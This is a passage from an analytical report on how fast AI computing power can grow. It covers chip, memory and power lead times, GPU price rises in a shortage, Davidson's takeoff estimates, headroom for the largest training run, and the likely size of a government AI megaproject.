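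The stock still falls far behind the old trend, by another nine to fourteen months for each year that purchases stay low. If spending recovered after four years, as telecom spending began to, the stock would be more than three years behind that trend.

The example assumes that purchases of computing power halve, but in a bust it would be dollar spending that halved. Each dollar spent on chips buys about 30 percent more computing power every year, so half the money would buy about 65 percent as much as the year before, and the stock would grow somewhat faster than in the table.

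Owners might also leave some chips idle, as telecom companies did with their fiber, but they would probably cut prices first, because chips cost less to run than to buy. Developers who could still pay would then get computing power cheaply. The glut would be shorter than telecom's, because fiber laid in 2000 was still usable decades later, while most of the chips from an AI boom would be out of use within five years.

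## How quickly money becomes working computing power

Investors can raise their spending on chips as quickly as they cut it, but factories take longer to respond. Even when every supplier has spare capacity, an AI chip takes months to make. Epoch AI estimates that a factory produces the computing part about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that a second plant joins that part to its memory about 8 weeks before shipping. The buyer then has to install the chip. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, but by late that year it took only weeks.

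The stock of AI chips is growing so fast that even a short delay in installing them keeps much of it out of use. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that only 16 million of them were running if installation lagged sales by three months, and 12 million if it lagged by six.

New money takes roughly four to seven months to become working computing power if suppliers have spare capacity. Otherwise it takes longer, because capacity has to expand first.

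### From the chip factory to the power station

| Stage | How long expansion takes | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | About 2 years to upgrade a plant, 4–5 to build one | Tight, but AI companies can outbid others |
| Advanced packaging | Capacity nearly doubled in 2025 alone | Easier than in 2024 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Several years for a new plant | Sold out, the main constraint |
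| Data centers | 1–2 years, up to 3 for very large ones | New capacity booked months ahead |
| Power | 2–3 years for a large power plant | Growing faster than forecasters expected |

Most of these times come from an Epoch AI analysis of lead times, which are the gaps between planning a project and having it in use.

TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. It can add capacity to an existing plant in about two years, most of which it spends waiting for machines from the Dutch company ASML. But AI companies don't always have to wait for new capacity. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used only about 12 percent of the world's most advanced chip production. Most of the rest went into products such as phones and PCs, so AI companies could get more by paying more. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026),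 Epoch AI expects this to get harder as AI chips move to TSMC's newer production lines.

Advanced packaging puts the computing part and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon. In late 2024 and early 2025, the same four companies used almost all of TSMC's packaging capacity, which limited how many AI chips anyone could make. TSMC expanded quickly, and the shortage eased during 2025. Its monthly capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers (discs of silicon) at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, using the midpoint of each estimated range.

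Memory then became the bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data very fast, and three companies make nearly all of it. A new memory plant costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, according to *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. SK Hynix, the leading producer, has sold its entire output for 2026. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for its new production lines and the machines to go in them, so a lack of money is not what limits supply. Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027.

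A data center with one gigawatt of power capacity costs about $38 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also thinks financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers. The largest sites can take longer to build than the times in the table. Meta expects its Hyperion site, of more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years.

Power has been less of an obstacle so far than it looked in 2024, when Epoch AI thought it would probably limit the largest training runs of 2030 before chips did. Epoch projected that power for American AI data centers would grow 47 percent a year, from 3 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 30 in 2030, which implies about 9.5 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by then, together more than that national total, although some of it may be abroad.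 Power could still become the limit later, because a developer that wants much more of it has to plan three to five years ahead, unless a government uses emergency powers to speed things up.

### Why bigger projects take longer, and why Colossus did not

Epoch AI argues that larger investments have longer lead times, which grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in computing power. A developer can rent $30 million worth of chips almost immediately. Buying up to $1 billion worth takes about six months, and a $3 billion data center takes one or two years. A $300 billion expansion would need new chip plants, which take four or five years to build.

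Lead times that lengthen with each tenfold increase in investment slow growth if investors wait to see what one increase earns before they pay for the next. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing power when Epoch AI did this analysis, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

Growth hasn't slowed yet. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. One likely reason is that developers order the next data center long before they know how much the last one can earn. If everyone orders far enough ahead, growth can be very fast even with long lead times.

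Long lead times do the most damage when buyers misjudge demand. Suppose a company orders chips two years in advance and expects its needs to double each year, so it orders four times what it uses today. If its needs grow 2.5-fold a year instead, it will need 6.25 times what it uses today and have only 64 percent of that, with no quick way to make up the difference. Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. In April, Albergotti (2026) reported in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* that people at several leading AI developers worried that they had spent too little, or had failed to secure the energy, chips or data centers they now needed.

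The best evidence that builders can beat the usual lead times is Colossus, the Memphis data center where xAI trained Grok 3. It held more than 100,000 H100 chips, and xAI finished it in 122 days, when projects of that size normally take one to two years. Epoch AI accepts that enough money and political will could shorten other projects too, and thinks lead times might grow by as little as four months for each tenfold increase.

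Colossus was a remarkable feat of construction, but it raised the record for computing power at an AI data center by only 25 percent. The previous record holder, a Google site in Nebraska, had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since Colossus, a pace at which 25 percent growth takes a little over two months.

xAI also bought chips that Nvidia was already making. Nvidia sold about 650,000 H100s and closely related H200s in the second quarter of 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate, and xAI needed only about 15 percent of that number. The fast construction put those chips to work sooner but didn't add to the world's supply. If every developer had tried to do the same that summer, most of them would have had finished buildings and no chips to put in them.

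### What extra money buys in a shortage

When supply can't grow, extra spending mostly raises prices. Suppose buyers plan to spend $100 billion on 100 units of computing power, then suddenly double their budget, but suppliers can deliver only 110 units. The price per unit rises by 82 percent, and twice the money buys 10 percent more computing power. The rest goes to the suppliers, who may use it to expand.

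In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the price of a GPU-hour, which is one AI chip rented for one hour, had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. It thought OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. The H100 had been on sale since 2022, and its rent would normally fall as better chips arrive. But in April, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that half the rental companies it asked had no H100s or H200s left. Customers had already booked all the new capacity due to open before August or September, and some were subletting parts of their clusters.

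The exact size of the increase is uncertain. The Chinese financial site 中财网, relaying a research report in *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), put the rise for one-year H100 contracts at nearly 40 percent. It also said that buyers of 1,000 chips were waiting about a year, twice as long as Epoch AI had estimated for such purchases. In October the average H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in one index of actual deals, but the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The shortage can therefore look milder or worse depending on which price an analyst uses.

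The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to late 2026, but prices still rose because demand grew faster.

AI companies got some of their extra supply by outbidding other buyers for memory. AI orders and supply agreements now take about half of the world's capacity for the two main types of memory chip, according to the market research company IDC (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027*). IDC expects the average price of a smartphone to rise 29 percent in 2026 and another 16.5 percent in 2027. Phone makers would then ship 953 million phones in 2027, a quarter fewer than in 2025. IDC doesn't expect relief until the second half of 2028, partly because new memory capacity will probably go to AI and servers first.

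Some of the memory going into data centers would otherwise have gone into cheap phones. The amount used for AI can therefore grow much faster than the total supply, but only until little is left to divert from other products.

### Davidson's estimate and the tripling of 2025

Davidson tried to estimate how fast chip production could grow if money were no obstacle. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, he assumed that after the wake-up, factory capacity would limit the world's supply of chips more than willingness to pay would. He then looked for industries that had expanded about as fast as they could.

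| Evidence | Growth rate | What Davidson took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the whole chip industry | 6–18% | 5–20% |
| TSMC's revenue | 14–29% | 15–30% |
| Munitions production in the Second World War | 20–45% | 20–30% |
| Time to build a chip plant | 14–35% | 10–25% |

These growth rates compound continuously, so a rate of 22 percent means growth of about 25 percent over a year.

Davidson gave the least weight to the industry's revenue because weak demand had held it back. TSMC was a better guide, since it could grow by taking business and staff from its rivals. Munitions makers had almost unlimited demand, but they converted existing factories, which doesn't work for advanced chips. For the last row, Davidson assumed the number of plants could double in the two to five years it takes to build one. He averaged the midpoints of the last three ranges in the right-hand column and got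 about 22 percent. A rate below 10 or above 40 percent would have surprised him, and he called his numbers in this part of the report "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

The world's installed AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. That is a continuous growth rate of 110 percent a year, five times Davidson's central estimate and well over twice the top of his range.

The comparison is unfair to Davidson in that his 22 percent refers only to the number of chips, and he counted improvements in each chip separately. Venkat Somala of Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. This is higher than the usual 30 percent estimate for chip improvements because it also reflects how quickly buyers switched to newer chips. Removing that 49 percent still leaves a doubling in 2025, which is a continuous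 rate of 69 percent.

Nvidia's sales show the same two effects. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, the computing power of the AI chips it sold rose 5.8-fold. It sold 2.7 times as many chips, and the average chip was 2.2 times as powerful because customers had switched to the H100. Nvidia had begun selling the H100 before ChatGPT came out, so some of this growth would have happened without ChatGPT.

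Most of the remaining gap probably comes from AI companies taking over capacity that already existed. Davidson was estimating how fast the world could make more chips of every kind. The AI chip market was already growing at about 30 percent a year, but he set that figure aside because he thought the growth came from displacing other chips.

AI could take over so much chip-making capacity because it started with a small share, which could double several times before anyone had to build a new factory for it. Davidson put the AI chip market at about $20 billion, less than 4 percent of the chip industry's $550 billion in revenue. The AI chips that Nvidia and Google added in the last quarter of 2022 had about as much computing power as 91,000 H100s, less than xAI later put into Colossus.

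Davidson's estimate may therefore be roughly right about the coming years, even if it was wrong about the years just after ChatGPT. If AI takes half of the world's memory capacity, diverting the rest to AI would only double its supply. CSIS puts data centers of all kinds at about 70 percent of memory output in 2026, and on that figure supply would rise by less than half. Chip fabrication leaves far more room, since AI took only 12 percent of the most advanced output in 2025, but the extra chips would be useless without memory.

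### How long a surge in spending takes to arrive

A rough calculation shows how much these limits would smooth a new surge. It uses the earlier example, in which purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and buyers suddenly want twice as much as planned. In one case, suppliers meet the new demand at once. In the other, they deliver 10 percent more than planned in the first year, 50 percent more in the second and twice as much in the third. This delivery schedule is a guess based on the lead times above. For each case, the table gives the total stock of chips relative to its trend and how far ahead of the trend that puts it.

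| Years after the surge | Suppliers deliver at once | Suppliers need three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6× trend, 6 months ahead | 1.06× trend, less than 1 month ahead |
| 2 | 1.84× trend, 8 months ahead | 1.32× trend, 4 months ahead |
| 3 | 1.94× trend, 9 months ahead | 1.73× trend, 7 months ahead |

Supply limits hold back nearly all of the jump in computing power in the first year and about half of it in the second. Most of it arrives by the third year if buyers are still willing to pay.

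A single supplier can still move much faster. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, according to Epoch AI. It shipped about 65 percent more chips, and they were more powerful. Memory and packaging take so long to secure that Google and Broadcom must have arranged much of this well before the third quarter began. So a company can't make a jump this fast in response to unexpected news.

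These limits would constrain a surge much larger than a doubling even more. Once AI has taken most of the chipmaking capacity it can divert, the number of AI chips made each year can grow only as fast as the factories do. Davidson's central estimate is that this number would grow by 25 percent a year. If the computing power each dollar buys also improves by 30 to 49 percent a year, the total bought would grow 1.6- to 1.9-fold annually. Even the top of his range gives about 2.2-fold, slower than today's 2.5-fold. Davidson expected heavier research spending to speed up chip improvement, but only after many years. If he is right about how fast factories can expand, investors could become far more enthusiastic about AI at the end of this decade and computing power could still grow more slowly than it does now.

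## The share of the world's AI chips used by the largest training run

The largest training run uses only a tiny share of the AI chips that already exist, so it can jump in size even when factories can't make chips any faster. A developer could make it several times larger within months by using more of those chips.

The run's share of the world's AI computing depends on three factors:

run's share = developer's share of the world's compute × part of that spent on research and training × part of that used in one run

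Each factor covers a whole year, so a run that uses all of a developer's research chips for four months uses a third of that year's research compute.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

The five hyperscalers own most of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI finds that their share rose by eight percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025. But they often rent their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips that their own AI labs don't use.

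Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading American developers used for research, training and serving customers. The last column below gives each estimate as a share of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the time, a total that assumes a three-month installation lag.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90 percent interval | Share of world |
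|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

With a six-month lag (12 million running), the shares rise to 15 percent for OpenAI and 51 percent for the five together. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent and thought the five together probably had less than half.

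Much of the rest does work that has little to do with frontier models. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business. In mid-2025, around half of Meta's ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Smaller developers, companies running freely downloadable models, and makers of video, biology and robotics models probably use a good part of the remainder.

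OpenAI's share was only around 7 percent a year earlier, since its computing power grew faster than the world's in 2025.

### How a developer divides its chips

OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and the other half for research and training. Research and training took a larger share in 2024, but most of that went to experiments rather than the final training of released models. Anthropic spent more than half of its 2025 compute budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

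No developer publishes the third factor, the part of its research compute that goes into its biggest run. One can still work out what a record-sized run would take. At 40 percent of peak speed, a common assumption for large runs, OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could do about 2.2×10²⁸ FLOP in a year, half of it for research. A run the size of Grok 4, at 5×10²⁶ FLOP, would take 4.5 percent of that half. For a developer of OpenAI's size, the three factors would then be

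11% × 50% × 4.5% ≈ 0.25%

xAI, which developed Grok 4, had far fewer chips than the larger developers. In February 2025 its Colossus 1 data center held 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run the size of Grok 4's in about ten weeks. xAI had the fewest chips of the five developers but carried out the largest known training run by concentrating its computing on one model, which the others could also do.

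### How much larger the biggest run could become

Davidson worked out this headroom in the *Takeoff speeds report*. Drew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, spent about ten hours estimating how much the world's chips could compute in a year at full speed. Lohn's estimate was 2×10²⁸ FLOP for separate graphics chips alone and 2×10²⁹ including the much weaker processors in devices such as phones. Davidson thought these numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

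Davidson then guessed that a single run could realistically use at most 10 percent of the computing that the world's AI chips could do in a year, for example 30 percent of the chips for four months. That capped a run at 2×10²⁷ to 2×10²⁸ FLOP. The record at the time was PaLM's 2×10²⁴, so the largest run could have grown 1,000- to 10,000-fold without anyone making another chip. He expected this room for growth to shrink to between 10- and 100-fold by 2030, because he thought spending on the largest run would rise 400-fold and the number of chips only about fivefold.

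The same sum for the end of 2025 starts from 16 million H100-equivalents, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second at 40 percent efficiency:

16 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2×10²⁹ FLOP a year

Ten percent of that is 2×10²⁸ FLOP, or 40 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Davidson assumed that chips run at full speed, which would raise the multiple to 100. He also counted gaming cards and, at the top of his range, phones, but these would be nearly useless for training a frontier model. By either multiple, the headroom had already shrunk to about what he expected for 2030.

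Grok 4 may no longer be the largest run. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, assuming 200,000 H100s and three months of training. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on LessWrong, gives the same figure, probably for Mythos 5. The number of chips has also grown. If the number running rose 2.6-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch AI's latest figure for world capacity, it is now about 42 million H100-equivalents.

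The calculation above also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. It is based on 16-bit numbers, but developers probably now train their biggest models with 8-bit numbers, which let an H100 do almost twice as many operations a second.

| Largest run | Chips running | Precision | Share of a year's world compute | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 16 million | 16-bit | 0.25% | 40× |
| Grok 4 | 12 million | 16-bit | 0.33% | 30× |
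| Mythos (unofficial estimate) | 16 million | 16-bit | 0.64% | 16× |
| Mythos (unofficial estimate) | 42 million | 16-bit | 0.25% | 40× |
| Mythos (unofficial estimate) | 42 million | 8-bit | 0.12% | 80× |

A reasonable central estimate is that existing chips would allow the largest training run to grow 40-fold, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. At the usual growth of 4.5-fold a year, this would take two and a half years. Davidson's figure of 1,000- to 10,000-fold would take four and a half to six years, so the biggest jump that existing chips allow is now much smaller.

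How fast a developer could use the headroom is even less certain. Davidson's "wild guess" was that the largest run's share would rise tenfold about every two years after the wake-up, although the summary figure in his report implies a tenfold rise in three years. He could imagine the share rising a hundredfold in one year, or only tenfold in four. He started from his estimate that the share rose tenfold every 18 months from 2012 to 2018, but he expected further increases to be harder to engineer.

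The share has recently risen more slowly than any of his central figures. If training compute grows fivefold a year and the world's stock of chips grows 2.6-fold, the share roughly doubles each year, whereas a tenfold rise in two years would require it to roughly triple each year. If the unofficial estimates for Mythos are right, the share may not have risen at all since Grok 4.

### What could raise the share quickly

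The table below is for a developer with OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025, starting from a training run the size of Grok 4's. The last column shows how long the same increase would take at the ordinary growth rate of 4.5-fold a year.

| Change | Increase in the largest run | Equivalent in ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|
| One run takes all research chips for four months | 7.3× | 1.3 years |
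| The run lasts nine months instead of four | 2.25× | 0.5 years |
| All chips that serve users move to the run | 2× | 0.5 years |
| The developer merges with Google DeepMind | 1.9× | 0.4 years |
| All five developers pool their chips | 3.5× | 0.8 years |

The first change would enlarge the run the most, and the developer can make it without anyone's permission. Combined with the second and third, it would make the run 33 times larger, close to Davidson's ceiling, but the developer would have to stop everything else for nine months.

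Mergers add surprisingly little, because no developer has much more computing power than the next. Even if a government forced all five developers to combine, pooling their chips would add less than a year of ordinary growth. A merger might matter more afterwards, since a single developer would not need five separate research programs and could devote more chips to one run.

In Davidson's most dramatic case, one company makes a deal with TSMC or Nvidia for most of a year's output and uses it for a training run 100 times larger than any before. Some deliveries are now large enough to make a smaller version possible. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. In four months, those chips alone could complete a run 17 times the size of Grok 4's, or about six times the unofficial estimate for Mythos.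 But other companies already plan to use most new chips, often under long contracts, and a buyer would have to compensate them.

Renting from a rival is more practical, and Anthropic has done it. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, by then about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equaled a quarter of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. The price was more than twice what Anthropic spent on computing in 2025, though Epoch AI suspects it included a large premium. The agreement gave one frontier developer the use of another's entire data center without adding to the world's supply of AI chips.

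### What holds developers back

The chips that serve users earn money. If Anthropic stopped serving customers for four months, it would lose around $23 billion in revenue at its third-quarter rate, and many of those customers would not come back. It also could not easily rent replacement chips during the shortage. In June, Epoch AI estimated that demand for the text that AI processes and produces was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing only three- to fourfold.

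A developer may also be unable to switch some of the chips that run its models to training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's models through their own services, which used roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Anthropic pays for this capacity but may not control it.

Research chips don't earn revenue directly, but using them all for one run means stopping the experiments that make large runs worthwhile. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites a podcast in which Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithm before they commit a great deal of computing to it. Grok 4 may be an example of what happens when they don't wait. xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet it was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect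 that it lacked other developers' algorithmic improvements.

A failed run would also be very expensive. If half of OpenAI's $50 billion computing budget for 2026 still goes to research, four months of research computing costs over $8 billion. A developer that spent that much on one run and got a disappointing model would have lost the money and learned little else in the meantime. It could reduce the risk by stopping a bad run early, but some problems appear only at full scale.

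A shortage of training data may also limit the benefit. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a model in 2028 will use about 2×10²⁸ FLOP, 15 times its figure for the largest model of 2026, but will need 4.5 times as much training data as it will have. A developer that jumped to that size today would have even less time to find more data.

Engineering looks like a weaker obstacle than it did when Davidson wrote. He worried about making a single run work efficiently across very large numbers of chips. Since then, developers have built individual sites big enough for a large jump in the size of training runs. Colossus 2, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could do a run 13 times the size of Grok 4's in four months if SpaceXAI used all of it. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage over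 225 runs of GPT-4's size every month by the end of 2027, equivalent to about nine runs of Grok 4's size.

According to Epoch AI's figures, the computing power of the largest site grows about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so a developer can put a growing share of those chips at one site. Reaching Davidson's ceiling would still be a much harder engineering problem. Thirty percent of today's chips is about eight times as many as Colossus 2 holds, so the developer would have to train one model across many distant sites at once.

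### Why longer runs soon stop helping

Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, but runs will soon stop getting longer because starting later lets developers use better algorithms and chips.

Suppose a run must finish on a fixed date. If it lasts L years, the developer has to choose its algorithms and chips L years before that date. Let r be the rate at which they improve, compounded continuously. The effective compute of the finished run is then proportional to

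L × e^(−rL)

The first part grows as the run gets longer, and the second shrinks because a longer run uses older technology. The product is largest when L = 1/r. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, r is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate, which has a 90 percent interval of 6 to 14 months. On current trends, frontier runs will reach the limit in May 2027, though the interval for that date is August 2025 to September 2029.

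The formula also shows that the benefit of lengthening a run becomes small well before the run reaches the limit. Extending a run from four months to nine uses 2.25 times as many FLOP but raises effective compute by only about 26 percent, so the increase in the previous table greatly overstates how much a longer run would improve the model. If algorithms started improving sixfold a year, perhaps because AI systems were doing some of the research, the best length would fall below six months.

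A developer can solve part of the problem by adding new chips during a run, which Epoch AI believes is possible with enough engineering effort. Changing the algorithm mid-run is much harder.

### What happens as the share grows

Using the headroom early leaves less of it for a sudden increase later. Davidson argued that a sudden fortyfold increase in training compute would be most dangerous when AI is about to become very capable, and that developers could rule it out by scaling up beforehand, while their models are still fairly weak. He called this conclusion counterintuitive and did not recommend acting on it, because larger runs today might themselves set off the wake-up and bring advanced AI forward by years, leaving less time to make it safe.

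The argument also holds only while developers keep the share high. If a developer did one enormous run and then went back to smaller ones, the chips would be available for another jump. The stock of chips grows 2.6-fold a year, so if the largest run stayed the same size for a year, fortyfold headroom would grow to about a hundredfold.

If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run would use up the headroom in five to six years. But some of that growth comes from runs becoming 1.4 times as long each year. If run length stayed constant, training compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year, and the headroom would last nearly twelve years.

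Developers could reach the limit of the world's supply of AI chips sooner. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If all five leading developers grew that fast, starting from their combined 38 percent, they would have every AI chip in the world in a little over three years.

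OpenAI's own plans are less extreme. It expects its data centers to have a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, and its chips keep becoming more efficient at the recent pace, its computing power would grow about 3.3-fold a year. The world's computing power is growing 2.6-fold a year, so OpenAI would have roughly 18 percent of it at the end of 2027. That is within the range of 15 to 20 percent that AI 2027 forecast for each of the two or three largest developers by then.

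Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips, their computing power can't grow faster than the world's for long. Either their growth has to slow or chip production has to speed up. For a while, a developer could still enlarge its biggest training run faster than its stock of chips grows by giving the run more of its research compute, but that would only postpone the slowdown and would leave less compute for experiments.

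Speeding up production to match would be very expensive. If the world's AI compute had to quadruple every year and chips became 30 percent more cost-effective each year, annual spending would have to triple every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $3 trillion in 2028 and over $9 trillion in 2029, close to 9 percent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to accelerate the economy dramatically.

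Without such a boom, the slowdown would be gradual. If the largest run grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips does now, instead of 4.5-fold, it would fall a little over four months further behind its old trend each year.

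## Government megaprojects

A government could postpone that slowdown, or suddenly increase the size of the largest training run, because it can spend money without needing a return and order companies to give up chips. People who favor this usually call it a Manhattan Project for AI.

### What exists in late 2026

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. This was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission did not say what the program should cost. Two years later, there is no public sign that Congress has funded one. The commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to finished models.

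Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which could still happen. He reasoned that officials would not leave such a powerful technology to startups.

The AI project closest in size to a government megaproject is Stargate, a private venture backed by OpenAI, Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) projects that Stargate's seven American sites will together exceed 9 gigawatts by 2029, enough to power about 20 million H100-equivalents, as many as the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. In April only the site in Abilene, Texas, was running, at 0.3 gigawatts by Epoch AI's corrected estimate, or about 3 percent of the plan. The plans have grown since then. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* now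 projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents for the New Mexico site in late 2028, up from 4.6 million in April. In August, Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (2026) reported a lease for a single campus about as large as the seven sites together.

The American government's own program, the Genesis Mission, is much smaller, at $5 billion (Washenko, 2026, *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*). Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend that much on capex in two and a half days. The Department of Energy leads the program and aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). By the department's count, the program supported 297 projects in its first year (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to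 Advance Super Intelligence*). Much of its computing may come from industry, since Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and others are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Genesis therefore applies existing AI to science and does little to enlarge the biggest training runs.

China has no known single AGI project either. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that China deliberately spreads freely downloadable models abroad, supported by state policy and capital. That money goes to several competing developers. The state's main chip investment fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in its third round in 2024, about a sixteenth of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

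### Epoch AI's calculation

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, is the most careful estimate of what an American project could do. In its scenario, the government starts the project, pools private computing power and spends about as large a share of GDP as past megaprojects did. Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 percent of GDP, which would be $122 billion a year today. NASA received about 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo program, which would be $244 billion a year today.

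Their first method starts from the Apollo figure:

1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, or $732 billion, and 80 percent of it goes on hardware.
2. Each dollar buys 2.2×10¹⁰ operations a second at first, which implies about $45,000 per H100. Performance per dollar improves 30 percent a year. The money therefore buys about 17 million H100-equivalents.
3. All of these chips train one model for 100 days. They run at 40 percent of their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which doubles that speed.
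4. The run takes 1.2×10²⁹ FLOP.

The second method extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American buyers and assumes that the project gets nearly all of those chips, or 27 million H100-equivalents. Berg and Ho put the resulting training run at 3×10²⁹ FLOP, although the assumptions in step 3 would give only 1.9×10²⁹. Either way, their headline figure of 2×10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 is a fair summary. That is 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3, then the largest known run, and 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

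They estimate that the project would be about two years ahead of schedule, but the lead depends on the assumed growth rate. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year from GPT-4 onward, it will reach 2×10²⁹ FLOP in late 2029, which would put the project 1.8 years ahead. At 4.5-fold growth the lead is 1.3 years, and at fivefold growth it is less than a year.

### Power

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They find plans for 8.8 gigawatts of new American gas plants in 2027 and think the government could direct these plants to the project for about $8 billion, plus a premium for speed.

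The power estimate looks too low. Stargate needs over 9 gigawatts for 20 million H100-equivalents, even though most of its sites will open a year later with more efficient chips. At that ratio, 27 million would need more than 12 gigawatts. The estimate is probably low because Berg and Ho scale power down to match 40 percent utilization. A chip that achieves 40 percent of its peak speed in training usually draws much more than 40 percent of its peak power. Without that reduction, their estimate would be 18.5 gigawatts, twice what the planned gas plants could supply.

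This would probably rule out a single site by the end of 2027, but it matters less if the project can train one model across many sites, because chips in existing data centers already have power. Builders are also finding more power than Berg and Ho expected. By November 2026, data centers in Texas alone had permits for about 26 gigawatts of on-site gas generation, according to Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*. Most of that still has to be built.

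### How much new public money would add

Berg and Ho acknowledge that they ignore how the project's own demand would affect chip prices. Whether this matters depends on what private companies do. The two methods give similar answers because American companies were already on course to buy about as much hardware as an Apollo-sized budget could pay for. If the government buys those chips instead, total demand stays the same and prices need not rise. But then the project adds hardly any chips to the country's supply, and the jump comes almost entirely from putting them under one owner.

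If companies keep buying too, the government's money adds to theirs. The table shows how much an extra $244 billion would add to the capex of the four largest spenders. The last column shows how long their capex would take to grow by that amount at 72 percent a year, the recent trend for the hyperscalers.

| Year | Private capex | Added by $244 billion | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $251 billion | 97% | 15 months |
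| 2025 | $416 billion | 59% | 10 months |
| 2026 (planned) | about $740 billion | 33% | 6 months |
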